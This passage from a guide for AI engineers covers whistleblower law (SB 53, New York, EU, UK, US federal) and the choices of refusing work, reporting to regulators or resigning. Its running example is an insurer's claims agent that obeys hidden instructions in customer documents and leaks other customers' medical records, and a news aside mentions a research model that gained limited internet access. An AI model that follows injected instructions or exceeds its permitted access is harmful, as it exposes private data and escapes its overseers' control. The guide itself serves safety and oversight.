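Frontier developers must notify covered employees of their rights. Receiving a notice is weak evidence that an engineer is covered, because a cautious company may notify everyone. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, even describes the duty to notify as covering all employees.

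Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel. Anyone who uses it must get monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The company's officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any officer or director a report accuses. A quarterly update is too slow to stop a launch, but it gives directors information that managers might otherwise keep from them.

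Good faith is enough to use the channel, but section 1107.1 prohibits retaliation only if the employee also had reasonable cause for their belief. The institute warns that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section. SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who made a report. Even an anonymous report should therefore include the facts that make the concern reasonable.

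### When an unfinished test may break the law

SB 53 also helps employees who aren't "covered employees." A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A company that skips a test its framework promises may be breaking California law. If so, any employee who tells a manager about it is reporting a breach of law, and section 1102.5 protects that report. The institute reads the two laws together in the same way.

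For an engineer with an unfinished test, a broken published promise is often a better argument than catastrophic risk, because comparing the promise with a test log is much easier than estimating a risk to more than 50 people.

The promise has to be in the published framework. An internal plan for 3,000 test runs isn't covered unless the framework incorporates it. A promise to "assess cyber risk before deployment" may leave the company free to decide how. The duty also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

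Timing is another difficulty. If the framework requires a test before release, the company may not have broken it until the release goes ahead, and section 1102.5 refers to information that discloses a violation. An engineer who can point to something that has already gone wrong, such as a required review that the company skipped, is on firmer ground. The report might read:

> Section 4 of our published framework commits us to test this model for biological misuse before deployment. We have finished two of the five tests, and the risk review due on 1 June didn't take place. I believe this breaches the framework, and that releasing the model on Tuesday would breach it again. SB 53 requires us to comply with the framework.

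The engineer doesn't have to cite the law, but doing so makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody raised a legal problem.

SB 53 also regulates what the company publishes. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, usually in the system card. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. If the system card describes an unfinished test as complete, the company may have broken the law even if the framework never promised that test. The company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but a documented objection sent before publication makes that defence much harder to use.

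### Which companies SB 53 covers now

According to the institute, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. Companies usually keep their training figures secret, so an engineer on the training team may know more than the public about whether their company qualifies.

| Company | Has it trained a model above 10²⁶ operations? | Was its revenue above $500 million? |
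|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Probably, if the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies counts |
| Anthropic | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Google and Meta | Not publicly confirmed | Yes |
| The insurer | No | It doesn't matter, because it trains no models |

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this count includes the later stages of training. SB 53 also counts those stages.

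"Most" implies that at least one model was above the line, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov writes in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more. That is an outsider's guess, and Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model.

An engineer at Anthropic therefore needs to know which model the skipped test was for. If the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, skipping a promised test probably doesn't breach SB 53's framework rule. But a covered employee could still report a catastrophic risk from that model, because the whistleblower rules apply to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes.

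McCandlish accepts that the threshold misses some capable models. He said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, and that since June Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether the definitions need updating.

### Critics and defenders of SB 53

Before SB 53, California didn't protect employees who reported a serious danger that broke no law, and AI companies could abandon their safety frameworks without legal consequences. The institute criticises many details of SB 53 but concludes that it "greatly improves" the state's AI safety law. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

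The legislature set high thresholds to regulate the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. A law about catastrophes also needs to exclude ordinary disagreements over test plans, which happen before almost every launch.

Critics object to this threshold. The institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths appears not to qualify, and that engineers can rarely calculate how many people a new kind of failure might harm. That uncertainty may discourage them from reporting at all. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) prefer the test of a "substantial and specific" danger, which the US government has used for its own employees for decades.

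The legislature also weakened the bill before passing it. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, or 0.002% of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer counts as large. The institute doubts that such a company would notice the fine, although a lawsuit by the employee could cost far more.

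The high threshold for catastrophic risk is a more serious weakness than the small fine, because an employee who can't meet it may have no claim. The framework rule partly makes up for this, but only if companies keep making specific promises. SB 53 lets them change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### New York, the European Union and Britain

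New York's law is much easier for an engineer to use. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects an internal report if the engineer reasonably believes that an activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and the institute notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify. A leak of private records usually doesn't endanger health or safety, so a report about one would be protected only if the engineer reasonably believes the leak breaks a law.

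The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce any systemic risks. By default, this group includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Releasing such a model before adversarial testing is complete could itself be a breach.

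The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so an engineer doesn't have to wait for the launch to report one. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, give feedback within three months and keep the reporter's identity confidential. The directive protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. SB 53 doesn't protect them, and the institute considers this a strong deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, so the details differ.

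The insurer pays claims in pounds, so suppose Lowe works in Britain. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects him if he reasonably believes that his report is in the public interest and shows either a likely breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. His note to Birch warned that outsiders could obtain medical records, which would probably breach the insurer's duty to keep personal data secure. He could make this clearer by adding, "I believe this would breach our data protection obligations."

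The facts in his note also help him legally. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a report needs enough specific facts to show one of the wrongs listed in the act. The failed tests, the fix and the lack of a retest would probably be enough, but the angrier version, with "we've barely tested this thing", might not be.

### Federal law in the United States

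Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about suspected breaches of financial law but didn't tell the SEC. The company fired him, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who reports only inside the company therefore isn't covered by it.

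The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports, but mainly those about fraud. It could apply if a public company told investors that a product had passed tests the company never ran, but not just because the tests were late.

Congress has considered several ways to fill this gap. None of them was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Introduced in the Senate in May 2025 |
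| Amendment to the annual defence bill | Give nearly identical protection, and extend it to contractors | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Create national AI rules with their own whistleblower protections, and override state AI laws for three years | Published as a discussion draft in June 2026 |

Sayidali and colleagues considered the defence bill the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress passes one every year. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still the committee's text. A senator's amendment provides no legal protection until it is part of the final law.

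Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published 269 pages of the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). In July, part of it became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Members will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed before a new Congress takes over in January 2027.

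A federal law could also reduce engineers' current protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state laws for three years, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the framework rule, skipping a promised test would no longer break California law, and employees who aren't covered would lose their best argument. An engineer who hears that Congress has "passed AI whistleblower protection" should check which state rules the new law replaced.

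### How the rules apply to three people

A safety evaluator at OpenAI in San Francisco is almost certainly a covered employee. If she has run only half of the biological tests promised in the company's framework, and the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, she can report that releasing it now would breach the framework. If the finished tests suggest that the model gives expert-level help with a weapon, she can also report a catastrophic risk. She can take either concern to her manager, the anonymous channel or the state's attorney general, and she doesn't have to try her manager first.

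A contract red-teamer who worked on the same tests has much less protection, even if he found the most dangerous result. Neither California law covers independent contractors. The institute suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that he is really an employee. If a staffing agency employs him, section 1102.5 applies to the agency, but the laboratory may still be able to stop using him. Staff of outside evaluators have the same problem, because SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation by the laboratory.

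The red-teamer can reduce the risk by including the problem in the test report he was hired to write. He can also ask the evaluator to raise it under her own name, since the law protects her. In New York, section 740 would cover him directly if he worked as an individual contractor.

The third person is a product engineer in California whose company is about to launch a companion chatbot. In early tests, it sometimes discouraged users who mentioned suicide from getting help, and the team hasn't finished testing the fix. SB 53 is unlikely to help her, even if her employer is a frontier developer. The chatbot might harm hundreds of people, but in separate incidents, and a catastrophic risk under the law has to involve more than 50 people in a single incident.

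She needs to rely on another California law. SB 243, also from 2025, bars companies from running a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If she reasonably believes that the company has no working protocol, section 1102.5 protects her when she tells her manager. If the protocol exists and she only thinks the team should test it more, her position is weaker. In New York or Britain, she could rely on the danger to users' health without identifying a law the company had broken.

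### Proving retaliation

An employee who claims retaliation usually has to show that they made a report the law protects, that the employer knew about it, that the employer then treated them badly, and that the report was part of the reason. The first three are often easy to document, but the fourth is much harder because few managers write down that they are punishing someone for a complaint.

California makes retaliation easier to prove by dividing the burden of proof. The employee has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's action against them. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. FindLaw reproduces the rule for section 1107.1, and the same rule applies to reports under section 1102.5.

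The employer may have had a legitimate reason for the dismissal as well as a retaliatory one. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a salesman said he was fired for reporting that his supervisor was ordering staff to mistint paint, while the company blamed his poor sales. California's Supreme Court ruled that he only had to show that his report had contributed to the dismissal, not that the company's explanation was false.

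Timing is useful evidence of retaliation. Under section 98.6 of California's Labor Code, courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report that section 1102.5 protects. The employer can rebut that presumption, for example with a warning about poor work dated before the report. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court found that an employer could proceed with a transfer it had already been considering, and that a gap of 20 months suggested no connection at all. This is one reason the dates of Ryan Beiermeister's objections and dismissal can't settle her dispute with OpenAI.

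Comparisons with other employees can make the timing of a layoff stronger evidence of retaliation. If a company lays off 50 of its 500 engineers a month after one of them reported a missing test, she had a 10% chance of being picked at random, so the timing alone proves little. If five engineers signed the report and all five are laid off, the chance of that happening at random is about one in 120,000. Layoffs aren't random, and all five may have worked on a cancelled project, but the company now has to explain why it chose all of them.

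Good evidence of retaliation might also include a sudden change in performance reviews, an explanation that keeps changing, or a manager who ignored the company's usual disciplinary process. The engineer should note when the manager learned of the report and who else knew. Retaliation is harder to prove when the report was anonymous, because the company can say it didn't know who sent it.

Even a strong case can take years. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research analyst, in 2012 after he told his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to skew his reports. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley and won before a jury. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that he didn't have to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. The next year an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely for the jury.

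California's two laws also let an employee ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues. The judge has to consider whether the treatment would frighten colleagues out of speaking up. The order doesn't stop the launch, and it can't stop the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated.

### When to see a lawyer

An engineer doesn't need legal advice before telling a manager that a test is unfinished, but it is worth getting some, if there is time, before accusing the company of breaking the law. A small change in wording can decide whether the law protects the report. The lawyer should be one who represents employees, and the engineer should bring the contract, the company's framework and a list of dates. If the launch is tomorrow, the engineer should send an accurate report today and call the lawyer afterwards.

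Any sign of punishment after a report, such as an unexpected poor review, removal from a project or an invitation to meet with human resources, is a good reason to get legal advice. The engineer should also get advice before signing anything that human resources offers.

Some deadlines are very short. In Britain, an employee has to apply within seven days of dismissal if they want a tribunal to keep their contract in force until the hearing. Sarbanes-Oxley allows 180 days for a complaint to the US Department of Labor. California's Labor Commissioner accepts complaints for a year, and New York allows two years to sue under section 740. An internal investigation may not extend these deadlines, so an engineer who waits for the company to finish one could lose the right to bring a claim.

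## Refusing to take part, reporting to authorities, and resigning

By this stage the engineer has asked everyone in the company who could stop the release to do so, and they have decided to go ahead. The engineer can accept the decision, refuse part of the work, report the company to an authority, resign, or go public. The choice depends mostly on how bad the harm could be and how much the people who made the decision knew.

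### Accepting the decision

Suppose Martin Cole has signed the risk acceptance for Tuesday's full launch, and the claims agent has passed the repeated hidden-instruction test. Ian Lowe still thinks the insurer should wait two days for the last 800 simulated claims.

Lowe should accept this decision because Cole knew what was missing, it is Cole's job to weigh it, and the insurer can correct most of the mistakes those runs might reveal. Lowe doesn't have to pretend to agree, and his objection stays on file. If the agent starts making wrong payments, or nobody finishes the tests by Thursday, Lowe has a new reason to raise the matter.

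The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) took a similar view of an engineer at a defence contractor. His managers had rejected his complaints about a subcontractor's costs and delays, then put him on probation when he persisted. Since nobody's safety was at stake, the board found that he had no duty to keep pressing his complaints, though he had a right to as a matter of conscience. It warned that he might lose his job if he did.

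Accepting the decision is much harder to defend if someone misled Cole about the tests, or if the harm would be severe and fall on customers who never agreed to the risk.

### What the professional codes require

NSPE's code is the strictest of the three main codes. It requires engineers who are overruled "under circumstances that endanger life or property" to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. It forbids them to reveal an employer's information without consent unless the law or the code itself requires it. Engineers must also refuse to sign plans that don't meet engineering standards, and if the employer insists, they must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. This last rule is hard to apply to AI, which has few settled standards for testing.

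Members of IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronic engineers, promise to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". They also promise to protect other people's privacy, which matters for a system that could leak medical records.

The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) leaves more to the engineer's judgement. It requires members to report signs of risk. If their leaders do nothing, "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The code also warns that careless reports can do harm, so members should assess the situation first.

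These codes have little force over most people who build AI. Few software engineers hold an engineering licence they could lose, and employers don't have to follow a code they never adopted. An engineer can still cite one to show that an objection follows a recognised professional standard.

### Refusing a specific task

A refusal is easiest to defend when it is narrow. Suppose that Helen Birch asks Lowe to remove the rule that a person must approve every payment above £500. He might reply:

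> I won't remove the £500 limit, because Martin's risk acceptance depends on it. Any change needs to go back to him. I can still run the remaining tests and be on call for the launch.

Lowe says which task he won't do and why, and offers to do the rest of his job. He shouldn't hide passwords, break the software or secretly work slowly. That could harm customers, and it would give the insurer a good reason to dismiss him.

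NSPE's *Duty of Government Engineer* (1992) concerns an engineer whose superior told him to prepare a permit for a power plant quickly and "avoid any hang-ups". The engineer refused because he believed the plant would break air pollution rules. The board found that he was right to refuse but would have been wrong to withdraw from the project, because the public needed a qualified person to hold that position.

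The board's reasoning isn't entirely consistent, since it also praised him for dissociating himself from further work. But an engineer who refuses one task and stays on the project can still see what happens next, and one who leaves may be replaced by someone more compliant.

After he refused, the department issued the permit without him. A manager can usually find someone else to do the work, unless the company's rules require that engineer's signature. An engineer who refuses can also be fired for insubordination. California protects employees who refuse to take part in something unlawful, but a launch with unfinished tests may be legal.

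### De George's conditions for going public

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a well-known test for when engineers should go public about an unsafe product. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes it in full. Engineers may go public if they meet three conditions:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. They have tried every channel inside the company, including the board.

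They have a duty to go public only if they meet two more:

4. They have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. They have strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

The test assumes that going public needs a justification. Many business ethicists think so because they believe employees owe their company loyalty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*. Others see employment as an exchange of work for money, which creates no duty of loyalty.

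The requirement to try every internal channel is a problem when a launch is four days away, because the company can delay its answer until after the launch. A version of the test in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* requires employees to use only as many channels as are reasonable given the danger to others and their own safety.

The requirement for documents is harder to meet when the complaint is about a missing test, because the engineer can't produce results from a test that nobody ran. A company that tests less therefore leaves its staff with less evidence. The engineer may still be able to prove that the company broke its own rules, but that is weaker than proof that the product is dangerous.

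Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, raises another objection by asking how anyone can call whistleblowing a duty when it so often ruins the person who does it. He cites a 1999 study by Rothschild and Miethe, in which two thirds of the whistleblowers interviewed had lost their jobs or been forced to retire, and 84% had suffered severe depression or anxiety. People with worse experiences may have been easier to find or more willing to talk, so these figures could overstate how badly whistleblowers usually fare. De George's original conditions don't mention the consequences for the whistleblower, but TU Delft's version takes them into account by requiring the engineer to expect to prevent the harm "at reasonable cost".

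The philosopher Michael Davis objects that the theory doesn't fit real whistleblowers. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (Davis, 1996), his main example is Roger Boisjoly, who testified about the Challenger launch after the crew had died, when his testimony could no longer prevent that harm. Davis thinks the purpose of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity. On his account, employees must speak out if they believe that their company is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it if they stay silent.

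In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) replies that Davis misreads both the theory and the Challenger case. He also argues that complicity can't explain why governments protect whistleblowers even when their reports badly damage a company. This is a strong point because the public cares more about preventing harm than about an engineer's clear conscience, so De George's test is the better guide to whether to go public. Davis's account is more useful for deciding whether to refuse a task, which concerns the engineer's own part in the harm.

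### A minor gap and a grave one

Now suppose the hidden-instruction test fails on Sunday. In 4 of 200 runs, the agent sends another customer's medical records to the attacker. At that rate, someone who submits 50 documents with hidden instructions has about a 64% chance of getting another customer's records at least once. Cole knows this and orders the full launch anyway. The chief executive supports him, and the chair of the board's risk committee doesn't reply in time.

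| De George's condition | 800 simulated claims missing | Hidden-instruction test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Probably not, since the insurer can correct most mistakes | Yes |
| Superiors told | Yes | Yes |
| Internal channels tried | Yes | Yes, as far as time allows |
| Convincing documents | No, every run so far is clean | Yes, the records of the four failures |
| Strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm | No | Doubtful |

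Lowe has no duty to go further if the gap is minor, and little justification for going public. If the gap is grave, he meets the conditions that permit going public, but a public warning could alert attackers to the weakness before anyone has fixed it.

The engineer should refuse to help launch the agent and report the failure to a regulator, which can ask questions without publishing the attack. The professional codes support this, although NSPE's rule mentions only life and property, so it may not apply to a leak of private records.

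### Reporting to an authority

The right authority depends on which rule the company may have broken.

| Authority | What to report | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | A frontier developer that breaks its published safety framework or creates a catastrophic risk | SB 53 doesn't cover most companies |
| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act by developers of general-purpose models | National authorities supervise most other AI systems |
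| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | False claims about safety or testing, and unfair treatment of consumers | It doesn't approve AI releases |

The AI Office has an online tool that accepts anonymous reports. Lowe works in Britain and is concerned about medical records, so he should go to the British data protection regulator instead. None of these bodies is likely to stop a launch within a day or two, and the engineer may hear little back, as with Shane Jones's letter to the FTC.

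Reporting a problem may not be enough if the engineer tells the wrong officials. NSPE's board considered a case in which a city engineer repeatedly warned her administrator and council members about overflows at the city's disposal plants. The board decided that she should have told the state authorities, and that not telling them made her an "accessory".

The strength of the evidence matters too. In another NSPE case, a quality engineer at a boiler manufacturer had test results showing that new valves could be unsafe. His supervisor overruled him, then fired him when he went to senior management. The board found he was justified in telling a federal agency. But in an earlier case, an engineer had only looked at a bridge wall and guessed that a defect had contributed to a fatal crash. He told his client, who told the public agency responsible. The board thought he would have overreacted if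 he had reported it to another authority before checking whether the agency had acted.

A report should give the product and version, the launch date, the rule at issue and the names of those who made the decision. It should also separate what the engineer saw from what others said. Lowe might write:

> My employer plans to launch version 14 of its claims agent to all customers on Tuesday 9 June. On 7 June I tested it with instructions hidden in customers' documents. In 4 of 200 runs it disclosed another customer's medical records. The chief operating officer knows this and approved the launch on 8 June. The test log and his signed approval are in the company's launch tracker. I can explain the attack to your technical staff.

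Lowe doesn't need to attach the log, because a regulator may be able to demand it. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

The FTC is investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law and hasn't established that either company committed any. But the inquiry shows that a regulator can obtain internal safety records without an employee copying them. An engineer can be very helpful to a regulator by identifying exactly which record to request. Because a regulator may read any internal note, engineers also have a reason to write all of them accurately.

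The engineer should contact an authority from a personal device, preferably after speaking to a lawyer. In Britain, the charity Protect gives whistleblowers free legal advice. An engineer who isn't sure how serious the problem is can first get an independent expert's opinion through the AI Whistleblower Initiative's anonymous consultations. Lowe might ask, without naming the insurer, whether four successes in 200 attacks is unusual for an agent with access to medical records.

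*Don't Blow the Whistle!* takes a much bleaker view of reporting, arguing that openly telling the authorities usually ends in disaster for the whistleblower, that legal protection usually fails, and that leaking information can be a better option. Leaking protects people whose employers can't identify them, but it wouldn't hide Lowe, who has already signed notes about the test. The law also often gives less protection to people who go to the press than to those who go to a regulator.

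### Resigning and the papers that come with it

Resignation makes sense when the engineer would otherwise have to take part in something seriously wrong, or no longer trusts the company to correct its mistakes. It is a poor way to stop a particular launch. If Lowe resigns on Monday, the company can still launch the agent on Tuesday, without the person who best understands the failed test. He should report the failure and hand over the results before he leaves, while he still has access to the records.

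The engineer should also read any exit agreement before signing it. A confidentiality clause protects the company's private information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even criticism based only on public facts. Neither can usually prevent someone from making a legally protected report to a regulator, but people may fear that a badly written one does.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. The company's exit papers included a non-disparagement clause, and staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and told the New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

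Vox reported on the agreements that May. OpenAI then said it would remove the clause and that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo's refusal is one of the clearest cases of a departing employee helping to change a company's rules, though the change also took a journalist with access to the documents. His refusal also made it easier for other former employees to speak.

### Jan Leike and the Right to Warn letter

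Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and, less than two weeks after his post, announced the board's Safety and Security Committee, which later gained the power to delay releases.

The timing suggests the criticism had some influence, but OpenAI was also beginning to train a new model and had other reasons to reassure the public. Leike lost his influence over OpenAI's research, but he joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month and could continue his own work there.

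In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

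Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering so few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was about Microsoft's Bing test in India. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

Some of what the signatories wanted has happened. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October, and California later required large AI developers to provide anonymous channels. The letter may have contributed to these changes, but it can't have caused OpenAI's anonymous hotline, which opened two months before the letter.

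### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his posts had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Leike's.

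Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. In an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said this meant he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. His resignation was therefore a warning about the industry's direction rather than a report of a skipped test, and Anthropic couldn't have resolved his concern by completing a test.

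Two senior Anthropic researchers supported Coxon without leaving, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that worry was greater among more senior employees. Their support made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer.

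Senator Bernie Sanders also took notice and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Within a week, Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic. METR's team started work there the following month.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists other events of that month, including OpenAI's pause in training, its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the White House accord. Coxon's posts preceded these events but didn't necessarily cause them. OpenAI attributed its pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow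 AI development. In Congress, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

Amodei's promise of outside access is the most plausible result of the resignation, because he made it soon afterwards and in response to the same debate. But he was already under pressure to do something similar after the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's own security incidents.

### Influence lost and attention gained

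Coxon gave up little direct influence over safety decisions when he resigned, because he worked on training models and had been at Anthropic for four months. Someone who runs safety tests or sits on a release review gives up much more by leaving, because they can no longer see the results, question a weak test or tell an outside evaluator which records to examine.

Hubinger and Marks kept that access and still got public attention. Their example is useful only where an employer tolerates public criticism, and the disputed dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni raise doubt about whether OpenAI does.

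The attention a resignation gets also depends on the employer. Reporters follow resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI, but few would write about an engineer leaving an insurer. Lowe would lose his access and probably get no publicity. If he can stay without taking part in the harm, he can do more for the customers by keeping his job, refusing to help with the launch and answering the regulator's questions.
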